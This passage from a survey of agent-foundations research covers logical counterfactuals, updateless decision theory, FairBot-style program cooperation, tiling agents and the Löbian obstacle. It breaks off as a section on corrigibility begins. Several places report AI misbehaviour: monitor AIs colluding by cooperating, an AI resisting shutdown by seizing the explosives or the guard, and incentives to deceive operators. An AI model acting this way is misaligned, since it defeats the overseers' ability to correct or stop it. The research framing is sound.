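A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a multi-level model has concepts within concepts. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* has similar aims and allows for levels. For instance, given points that form four clusters in two larger groups, it favours a model with separate variables for the groups and the clusters, each attached only to the points it affects. If two agents' models meet its standard perfectly, they will agree on each concept when it is taken together with the broader concepts above it. *Condensation* provides a way to judge layered models, but not a procedure for learning one from sense data.

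### Rulings

- *Ontology Identification* is partly solved, because Wentworth and Lorell prove when one model's concept must be a function of another's latent variables, but only for natural latents and for agents that make the same predictions.
- *Multi-Level World-Models* is reformulated, because researchers now mostly search for human concepts in networks that ordinary training has produced, and they can confirm success only for concepts that people can check.
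- *Generalizable Environmental Goals* is reformulated as eliciting latent knowledge and detecting measurement tampering, and both remain open because no method is known to work when people cannot tell that the sensors are wrong.

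## Logical counterfactuals, updateless decisions and programs that read each other

An agent that has found the objects its goal refers to in a model of the world still has to choose an action. It must compare what would happen under each option, and if it is a deterministic program, all but one of those options are actions it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein divide this into two problems. The first, *Theory of Counterfactuals*, is to find a way of reasoning about unchosen actions that yields a procedure which always finds the best action available to a given agent in a given environment. The second, *Logical Counterfactuals*, is narrower: to work out what would follow for other algorithms if a deterministic procedure selected a different action from the one it really selects. They think the first problem probably cannot be solved without solving the second.

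The test case is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by its physical effects, so two copies that follow it both defect. But the copies run the same program, so it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects.

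Soares and Fallenstein want counterfactuals that respect such logical links. The obvious rule, that all identical copies change together, leaves it unclear whether to count a copy written in another programming language, or a program that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

*Evidential decision theory* avoids these questions, because an agent that follows it picks the action that would be the best news. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents cooperate with their twins for this reason. The usual objection is that an action can be good news without improving the outcome. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, an agent that gave up smoking would avoid the bad news without lowering its risk of cancer.

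### Choosing a policy before the evidence comes in

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent works out which policy looks best from its prior, then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it has made, instead of choosing the act that looks best given that observation.

The difference shows in *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. From the prior, the two policies are worth

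EU(pay on tails) = ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,
EU(refuse on tails) = $0.

So the UDT agent pays. An agent that updates on the coin refuses, because it knows it can no longer win the $10,000. But if that agent could have rewritten its own program before the toss, it would have made itself pay.

Both copies in the prisoner's dilemma follow whatever policy UDT selects for their shared program, so they cooperate. But the agent still has to know which parts of the world depend on its program's output. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that finds this out by proof. It has its own source code, A, and the source code of the world, U, which returns the agent's payoff. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs a, then U returns u" and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The agent doesn't need to be given a list of its copies, because it can prove that two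 differently written programs always give the same output.

### Five dollars or ten

The weakness of this method is that in ordinary logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10. In the version in Demski and Garrabrant's survey of embedded agency, the agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

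1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find.
2. Then the agent takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The first half of P is therefore true. So is the second half, because the agent does not take the ten.
4. The agent's own theory can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.

If the search is long enough, the agent finds this proof and takes $5. This is the *five-and-ten problem*. The agent's theory is sound and P is true, but P is useless for making a decision because the part about the $10 is true only because the agent rejects the $10.

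A partial remedy, which decision theorists compare to a game of chicken, is to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. A sound theory then cannot prove that the agent will reject the ten. The theory can easily prove that taking the ten pays $10, so a proof that taking the ten pays $0 would amount to a proof that the agent will not take it. The misleading proof therefore no longer exists, and the agent takes the $10, provided that its search for proofs that it will not take an action goes slightly further than its main search.

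### Troll Bridge

In 2019 Demski published *Troll Bridge*, a case that this remedy does not fix, and credited the underlying results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays where it is. If the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll will destroy the bridge and the agent will lose 10. The bridge looks safe, since practically all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

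Suppose the agent crosses only if it proves that crossing gets it 10, or if it proves that it will not cross, in which case the chicken rule makes it cross. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Then the agent has found one of its two proofs. Arithmetic also proves that the agent crosses, because anyone can check a finished computation step by step.
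3. If the agent found a proof that crossing pays 10, arithmetic proves that it gets both 10 and −10. If it found a proof that it would not cross, arithmetic proves that it both crosses and does not.
4. Either way arithmetic is inconsistent, so the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. Q is therefore true.
5. Arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

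The agent stays put in front of a safe bridge. In the five-and-ten problem, a slight change to the agent's rule removes the misleading proof, but here the rule already includes such a change and the proof survives. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether arithmetic is consistent, and a good account of counterfactuals should presumably hold arithmetic fixed while the agent imagines crossing, even if one could defend the agent by saying that crossing would be evidence of an inconsistency.

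### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the approach its best-known philosophical statement in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They argue that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and ask which output would have the best results if it occurred everywhere the function is computed. They represent this by adding a node for the function's output to an ordinary causal diagram. Arrows lead from the node to the agent's action, to its copy's action and to any accurate prediction of either, so changing the node changes all of them.

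The diagram gives the right answer for the twins, but to draw it, someone has to decide which things depend on the function's output. Soares and Fallenstein posed this problem in 2014, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for solving it.

Two philosophers published detailed criticisms. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) objects that functional decision theory can recommend a choice that is plainly bad for the person making it. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. Because he values existing, the theory recommends that he have children, even though he would be miserable.

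William MacAskill (2019) gives a starker case. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 and the left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has truthfully told the agent in a note that the left-hand box contains a bomb. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left-hand box, even though doing so is fatal.

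Defenders reply that one must compare the policies across all the cases an agent might face. An agent that always takes the right-hand box pays $100 every time. An agent that always takes the left-hand box almost always finds it empty and dies with a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Judged beforehand, the second policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. The arithmetic is correct, but MacAskill's agent chooses after seeing the note. The dispute is over whether the rational choice is the one that serves the agent now or the one that follows from the best policy, and nobody has found a neutral test to settle it.

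MacAskill's other main objection matters more for the 2014 problems. He argues that which function a physical device computes can depend on how people interpret its symbols. Two calculators might display different marks for the same inputs and still do the same arithmetic under different conventions. If there is no fact about which function a device computes, there may be no fact about which devices would change along with the agent's decision.

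### What remained puzzling

An agent could also try to estimate counterfactuals with a logical inductor, by dividing the price of "I take the ten and get $10" by the price of "I take the ten". But if the agent never takes the ten, both prices fall towards zero, and traders lose almost nothing by holding absurd views about the ratio. In 2017 Garrabrant listed this as one of two major obstacles to basing decisions on logical inductors. The agent could occasionally act at random and use the results to correct the prices, but this fails if random actions have different consequences from deliberate ones. For example, if a troll destroyed the bridge only when the agent crossed at random, the agent would learn never to cross.

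Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns updatelessness. Suppose the counterfactual mugger uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. To choose as UDT requires, an agent that has calculated the digit must consider the case from an earlier point of view, in which the digit could still have been odd or even. A logical inductor has a different earlier state for each day, and the theory does not determine which one should set the policy. An agent that goes back too far will rely on very poor mathematical judgement.

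In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track, and he listed the problems it had uncovered. One was still how to define logical counterfactuals. Another was that UDT assumes an agent can inspect its own source code, which people cannot do. He also described a population in which most agents are updateless, a few are causal, and nobody can tell which are which. With the payoffs above, if 90% of agents are updateless and cooperate, an updateless agent averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a causal agent that always defects averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

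Critics of updatelessness also doubt that an agent can choose a policy both early enough and well enough. An agent gains by committing before its rivals do, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought things through. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no general rule settles how much an agent should commit to in advance and how much it should leave open to what it learns later. This is a serious practical objection, because the calculation for counterfactual mugging assumes a prior good enough to bind the agent forever.

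### FairBot

The most successful research in this area replaced the copy with an opponent whose source code the agent can read. J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 described programs that cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if the opponent's code is identical to their own, and otherwise defect. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching programs, since the opponent's program would then defect. But the programs also defect if their code differs by even a comment.

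*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) has programs search for proofs about each other instead of comparing code. Its program *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it. The outcome when two FairBots play each other is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that both searches would fail.

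In fact they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A ∧ B) implies both □A and □B.
3. From steps 1 and 2, arithmetic proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves A ∧ B. Both searches find their proofs, and both programs cooperate.

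The same kind of self-fulfilling proof that makes the five-and-ten agent go wrong lets two FairBots cooperate. The argument that they cooperate depends only on what the programs do, so the two FairBots can be written in different languages and, under mild conditions, can even use different formal systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, which earns it 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which must also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against the unconditional cooperator. For the second proof it needs a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will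 find no proof of the false statement that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove that it contains no such proof.

### Searches that have to end

These programs may search through proofs of any length, so no computer could run them. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do when facing each other. Each either guessed wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

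Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". For FairBot, Critch's theorem means that if the proof system can prove, for every k,

□ₖ p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold above which p(k) is true for every k. With p(k) as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", the condition holds by design, so they cooperate once k is large enough. The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem and keeps count of the characters. It works because a proof that covers all large k has a fixed length, and applying it to one particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. For large k, the result is far shorter than k. Critch extends the argument to any two programs that provably cooperate on finding a short enough proof that the other will, even if the programs are otherwise unlike.

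Levine recounts that ten years later, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems, and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026, according to Levine, whose survey refers to the "repaired cooperation argument". The hypothesis requires the search limit to grow faster than the work needed to check proofs inside the system. The 2016 proof treats this as a fact about the functions and then uses it within the formal system, which may be unable to prove it. Levine's phrase "internal domination" refers to this step. The original example is unaffected, because its limit is k and a proof system can easily establish how fast k grows.

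That case now has a computer-checked proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) chose one specific proof system and proved the bounded theorem for it in the proof language Lean. Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. Critch had assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes a number of characters proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for the theorem.

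But it is enough only for very large k. The argument requires checking proofs whose length grows roughly like a power of log k. Even if that length were just log₂ k, with no other overhead, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would be smaller than k only once k exceeded about 10³². The real threshold could be far lower, but nobody has calculated it. Levine lists the general question as an open problem: given a proof of □P → P with k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be? With a polynomial bound and explicit constants, programmers would know how long a search to allow.

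A second open question about length affects PrudentBot. A program that relies on another program's search failing needs a proof of that failure. The basic example is a consistency proof, which shows that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove this for each n by checking every case, and logicians know that the proof needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε above 0. Nobody knows whether about n symbols would be enough. If PrudentBot and its opponents all have the same limit k, it cooperates with itself and with FairBot only if certain proofs of failure fit within k, and Duclaux and colleagues show that this would require consistency proofs of about that length. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to carry over to limited searches "with the right parameters". That is now certain for FairBot, but PrudentBot may need a longer limit for its second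 search.

Duclaux and colleagues also weaken the assumption that programs can read each other's code. Their programs receive a signal that narrows down which program the opponent is, and cooperate if they are confident enough that they would cooperate with that opponent. In simulations with eight simple programs and a required confidence of 80%, no population reached full cooperation when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, and all of them did at 48%. When the programs required certainty, full cooperation took complete transparency. This begins to address Soares and Fallenstein's question about imperfect copies, though only for a very small set of programs and with an assumption about the unproved cases. Duclaux and colleagues present the result as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other would be colluding if they cooperated.

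### Why cooperation is not a theory of counterfactuals

Critch argues that two FairBots in separate rooms challenge causal decision theory. Neither program's printed answer affects the other's, so a causal theorist might say that one of them would gain by printing "defect". Critch correctly replies that this outcome is unavailable, because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. But a causal theorist can account for this, because the opponent reads the program before acting, so the choice of program causally affects what the opponent does. A pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, and analysing that game doesn't require logical counterfactuals.

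FairBot does not use them either. It ignores the payoffs and never compares cooperating with defecting. Its designers made that comparison and wrote the result into its rule. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because Löb's theorem now supplies the proof of defection. In both cases, the theorem makes the statement that the programs try to prove come true, whether or not the resulting payoffs are good.

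A program that does reason about its own options still runs into the five-and-ten problem. Critch, Dennis and Russell also described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that it defects against every program if its search limit is large enough. If it finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

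There is also no agreed sense in which any of these programs is the best. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program X, some opponent cooperates with everyone except X, so no program can do best against all opponents. The same problem arises when they consider only programs that, like FairBot and PrudentBot, act on what they can prove about others' behaviour. If two such programs differ at all, a third can cooperate with one and defect against the other. Some opponents also reason so slowly that a given program, whose power of prediction is finite, misses a chance to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues left open whether any useful definition of optimality survives these objections. They concluded that their theorems show that a better approach to decision theory is possible, but do not show that it is practical.

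### Rulings

- *Theory of Counterfactuals* is open, because proof-based agents refuse to cross a safe bridge, functional decision theory needs somebody to supply the logical links, and no other known procedure always finds the best action.
- *Logical Counterfactuals* is open, because the theorems about FairBot and its relatives establish what programs will do, and there is still no accepted definition of what would follow if one of them did something else.

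## Trusting a smarter successor

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it also makes it hard for an agent to approve a more capable version of itself. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a less capable system that improves itself or creates a successor, rather than design a superintelligent system directly. The result would then depend on how well the first system reasons about the later ones.

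The 2014 agenda poses two problems about trusting a smarter successor. *Vingean Reflection* is the problem of how agents can reason reliably about smarter agents without working out in advance everything those agents will do. *Löbian Obstacle* is the problem of how agents can gain very high confidence in agents that reason similarly, while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference.

### Trust without prediction

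The first problem takes its name from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict a mind smarter than theirs. If a parent agent could calculate its successor's action in every situation, it could take those actions itself, and the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle*. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has to devise strategies that nobody has listed.

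People can clearly sometimes trust a system without being able to predict its actions. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov. They knew how it searched the tree of possible moves, and that was enough to conclude that it would choose moves aimed at winning and choose them competently.

Standard expected utility theory does not describe this kind of reasoning. To calculate the expected utility of building a successor, an agent must work out what the successor would do and what would follow. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares therefore studied agents that use formal proofs, which can cover every action a successor might take without listing them. They did not expect real systems to base all their behaviour on proofs, but they considered proof the best available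 model of abstract reasoning.

An agent that relies on proofs seems unable to verify even a successor that follows exactly its own rule. This is a more serious problem than the general limit that no program can decide for every possible successor whether it is safe. A cautious agent can work around that limit by rejecting any successor it fails to verify.

### How the obstacle arises

Suppose a parent and its successor both use a theory T, and each takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T of Safe(b), the statement that b is safe. Before building the successor, the parent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The symbol □ means "T proves".

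1. The successor takes b only after finding a proof, so the parent can prove "if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b)".
2. To conclude that b is safe, the parent also needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if it already proves Safe(b).
4. The parent would therefore need a separate proof of safety for each action the successor might take, which is what the Vingean principle rules out.

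The parent can't even rule out that its successor will take actions the parent knows are dangerous. Suppose T proves that releasing a certain gas is not safe. The successor would still release the gas if it found a proof that doing so was safe. That could happen only if T were inconsistent. But T cannot prove its own consistency, so the parent cannot prove that the successor won't release the gas.

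One workaround is to give the parent a stronger theory than its successor. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, and let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom "if PA proves P, then P" for every statement P. PA+2 adds the same axioms about PA+1, and PA+3 adds them about PA+2. An agent that uses PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2, because the axioms PA+3 adds supply step 2. That successor can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. But the agent that uses PA cannot approve another agent that uses PA, so the line ends there. Each generation is supposed to be more capable than the last, but it has to use a weaker theory.

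In 2016, one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers suggested something like starting the agent with PA+1,000,000. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that such methods help "in a sense" but miss the underlying problem. MIRI wanted to know why the best models of abstract reasoning fail when applied to themselves. It was not planning to run agents of this kind, so picking a big number would not answer that question.

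### The procrastination paradox

In a 2013 draft on *tiling agents*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for endless lines of successors. An agent *tiles* if it is willing to create successors that share its important properties, as one tile follows another across a floor. One of the draft's constructions, called Marcello's waterfall, uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next can be trusted.

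The waterfall gets past the Löbian obstacle but has another problem. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, and the day does not matter. Each day the agent either presses it or proves that its successor will make sure it gets pressed. On the first day, the agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will, and that whatever the successor proves is true. So the agent doesn't press the button. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

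In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe the *procrastination paradox*. They show that in one logical model, naive designs either trust their future versions so much that each one leaves an important task to the next and it never gets done, or cannot trust them at all, which ends the line of successors.

*Parametric polymorphism*, later called *model polymorphism*, avoids both failures by adding a countdown. The theory contains a symbol κ for some whole number that it does not specify. The agent's goal might be to keep a building safe for κ days. If the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude only the same statement about κ − 1:

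if κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

This is enough to approve a successor. Suppose the successor takes over tomorrow and acts only if it can prove that the building will be safe for κ days from then. The parent can conclude that the building will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If the parent also keeps it safe today, the total is κ days. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the parent's conclusion is weaker than the statement the successor proved. The successor can use the same theory as the parent, with the same κ.

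The countdown also prevents procrastination. If the goal is to press the button within κ days, the agent cannot prove that waiting is good enough, because it cannot prove that κ is greater than 1. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that agents of this kind never discover anything about κ, including that it has run out, and that they can always tile, so the line of agents need not end.

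*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a set of notes from a MIRI summer workshop, compares these schemes and a variant called the consistency waterfall. It also covers an approach based on probabilities.

| Scheme | Endless line of successors? | Avoids procrastination? | Trusts an exact copy of itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcello's waterfall | Yes | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall | Yes | Yes | No |
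| Model polymorphism | Yes | Yes | In the future, for some goals |
| Probabilistic reflection | Not known | No | Not known |

The last column matters because a waterfall agent, which trusts only agents that use the next theory on the list, wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. An agent that uses model polymorphism can leave its code alone, but only for goals that fit the countdown. It also trusts a copy of itself only about later decisions, so if it sees a copy work through a difficult choice that it now faces too, it cannot save time by making the choice the copy made.

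An agent has trouble trusting even its own notes. If it proves a theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it generally cannot infer that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver suggested letting agents act on "it is provable that P" as if it were P. This solves the notebook problem, but according to the workshop notes it does not solve the original obstacle.

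### Reflection in a proof assistant

In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar developed model polymorphism further in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. They implemented a reflection principle for HOL, a higher-order logic system for writing computer-checked proofs. The principle lets the system infer certain statements from statements about them in its own logic.

One external reviewer for Open Philanthropy noted that the paper did not test this on any self-updating program. It formalised a proof system but apparently provided no program inside HOL that could check proofs, which a self-updating program would need. The reviewer considered the project high-risk and high-reward. Soares agreed, and added that the follow-up, which Kumar led with support from the Future of Life Institute, had been "slow going" because HOL itself needed more development. By March 2019 Kumar was a safety researcher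 at DeepMind (Creighton 2019, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*).

Soares said that MIRI hoped to test the theory in code and to encourage specialists in program verification to make tools for self-modifying systems. He said MIRI did not intend anyone to build practical AI out of reflective theorem provers. The HOL work shows that some reflection is possible in a real proof assistant, but it does not loosen the restrictions on model polymorphism.

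Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the obstacle mattered at all. One thought it would probably not arise for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence people use. Soares largely agreed, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time, but he wanted a theory of how they do so. He also argued that a rule of thumb is unlikely to work well if it approximates something that would not work. This is a good reason to study self-trust, though it gives less support for studying it through proofs.

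### Probabilities instead of proofs

Yudkowsky wanted something like proof mainly because a self-improving system may change itself many times. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he argues that each change should not add a significant independent risk of catastrophe. If each change carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of getting through 100 changes would be about 37%. But a 1% doubt about the logic that all the changes rely on is a single risk, so it would leave a 99% chance. A reasoner therefore doesn't need to be certain of its logic, provided that its doubts don't add a new risk with each change.

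Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz had studied a probabilistic form of self-knowledge in 2013. Their reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. Whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain of that:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner can know its own probabilities to any precision, but not always exactly. Suppose a sentence G is true exactly when P(G) < ½. If P(G) were below ½, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above ½, the reasoner would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be ½, and the reasoner remains unsure whether P(G) is below ½. A reflective oracle handles a self-contradictory program in a similar way.

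The scheme suffers from a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox, and the workshop notes leave open whether it overcomes the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein were less optimistic, because many similar obstacles had reappeared in early probabilistic logics. Both points can be right, since removing one barrier to self-trust does not guarantee that the resulting trust is reliable.

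Garrabrant and colleagues came closer with logical inductors, proving that a logical inductor treats its later prices as better informed than its present ones. But believing one's later estimates is a much weaker commitment than approving a successor's actions. An inductor may expect next month's price for "the bridge will hold" to be more accurate than today's and still have good reason to stop next month's agent from crossing. That agent might have a different goal or compare its options badly, and a logical inductor's estimates for actions it never takes can be absurd. Like most results about logical inductors, the theorem also holds only eventually, so it does not show whether the agent should trust its successor by the time it has to decide.

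A restricted theorem does cover actions. If an agent chooses actions using a logical inductor's expectations, and those expectations converge fast enough, the agent eventually trusts its own future actions over any other efficiently computed sequence of actions. But the guarantee extends only a fixed number of steps ahead.

### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

Abram Demski has led the main recent work on the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proofs of safety with preferences. An agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. The paper examines when UDT agents trust themselves in this sense.

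An agent using the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once gains nothing by rewriting itself if the world rewards only outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so both are worth the same. But this involves no trust in a successor, because the agent has already chosen all its later actions in one calculation.

An earlier version of UDT chooses one action at a time, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. It then gets $5 when it could have had $10, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.

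Demski and colleagues assume that such conflicts do not arise and that each self-modification fixes just one later action. They then argue as follows.

1. Forcing a later action is worth the same as pretending to do so and then taking that action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and an action later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later action to whatever its calculation of the best combination picks.
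4. Because the agent's choices do not conflict, its ordinary decision rule would pick the same later action.
5. The agent knows that it follows this rule, so it gains nothing by forcing the action.

The theorem only just satisfies the Vingean principle. The agent does not need to know which action it will later take, but step 3 requires it to estimate the value of that choice as accurately as if it had already done the calculation. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A real agent might value a particular action at 8 and "whatever I decide tomorrow" at only 7, because it might make a mistake tomorrow. It would then prefer to commit to that action today. The later agent also uses the same prior and the same rule as the earlier one, so the theorem does not show how to trust an agent with better judgement.

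Demski and colleagues want to replace the ideal prior with something like a logical inductor. A policy would have to prescribe an action for every belief state the agent might reach. But at any time the inductor has priced only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any of them. The inductor therefore has no price for the possibility that it will hold those beliefs. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that solves this problem, but Demski and colleagues still only conjecture that a tiling theorem will follow.

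A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens step 3. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, its preference for a self-modification is at most ε. When the agent learns from repeated choices, the average error tends to zero under further assumptions about how its choices are related or how much it explores.

A guarantee about average error is weak for this purpose. An agent could err at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever while its average error tended to zero. If one of those mistakes permanently changes the agent's own rule, the agent may get no chance to learn from it. Demski and colleagues expect that realistic theorems will have to limit self-modification, because an agent cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time.

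### Recent work and who is doing it

Some recent work still relies on proofs. *Payor's lemma*, named after James Payor, is related to Löb's theorem but has a much shorter proof. If a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

1. If x is true, then so is □x → x. The theory can therefore prove □x → □(□x → x).
2. Together with the assumption, this gives □x → x.
3. Since the theory has proved □x → x, it also proves □(□x → x), and the assumption then gives x.

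The lemma is useful for cooperation. If x means "everyone in the group cooperates", and each member cooperates if it finds a proof of □x → x, then everyone cooperates. But this works because the members' own decisions make x true, whereas the safety of a successor's new chemical plant does not depend on anyone's willingness to act on a proof. A small tiling result from 2025 is closer to the 2014 question. Its agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. This is a good policy if everything the theory proves is true. People may reasonably believe that, but the theory cannot establish it.

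Another option is to leave part of the system unchanged. A reader of Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* was more interested in a fixed learning algorithm that could still produce a very powerful system. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposed that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, now that verification tools and language models have improved. If the program that checks the proofs never changes, no agent has to approve a new checker, and this obstacle doesn't arise. However, the system can then never improve the logic it uses to check itself.

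Few people work on the problem. The *Theory* page of a 2025 review of alignment research counts four papers on tiling agents. Demski wrote a post titled "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" and has since looked for collaborators through AI Safety Camp, a programme for volunteer research teams. The project now covers more than successors. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also wants tiling results to help explain when people can trust AI systems and when an AI system would leave human decisions alone.

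### Rulings

- *Vingean Reflection* is partly solved, because proof-based agents can approve successors that find proofs they have not found themselves, but the theorems for agents that maximise expected utility do not yet cover a successor with better judgement.
- *Löbian Obstacle* is partly solved, because model polymorphism lets an agent trust successors that use its own theory without putting tasks off forever, but only for goals that fit a countdown.

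## Agents that accept correction and shutdown

An agent that can trust its successors will pass its goals on to them, including any mistakes its programmers made. The programmers may then want to correct the agent or switch it off. Almost any goal gives the agent a reason to resist, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if nobody is pursuing it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard ready to blow up an AI at any sign of defection. A very intelligent AI could prevent this by first taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard.

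On the 2014 list, *Corrigibility* is about how an agent can take into account that it may be dangerously flawed, and *Utility Indifference* is about designing a utility function that lets people change the agent's goals without giving the agent an incentive to cause or prevent the change. The 2016 problem, *Averting Instrumental Incentives*, also covers incentives to deceive operators and compete for resources.

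Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent that has no incentive to deceive its programmers, rather than one that tries and fails. Penalties for deception are therefore inadequate, because the agent would look for tricks that the definition of "deception" misses. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) add that it is a mistake to run a program that searches for ways to harm people, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

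### Making shutdown worth as much as carrying on

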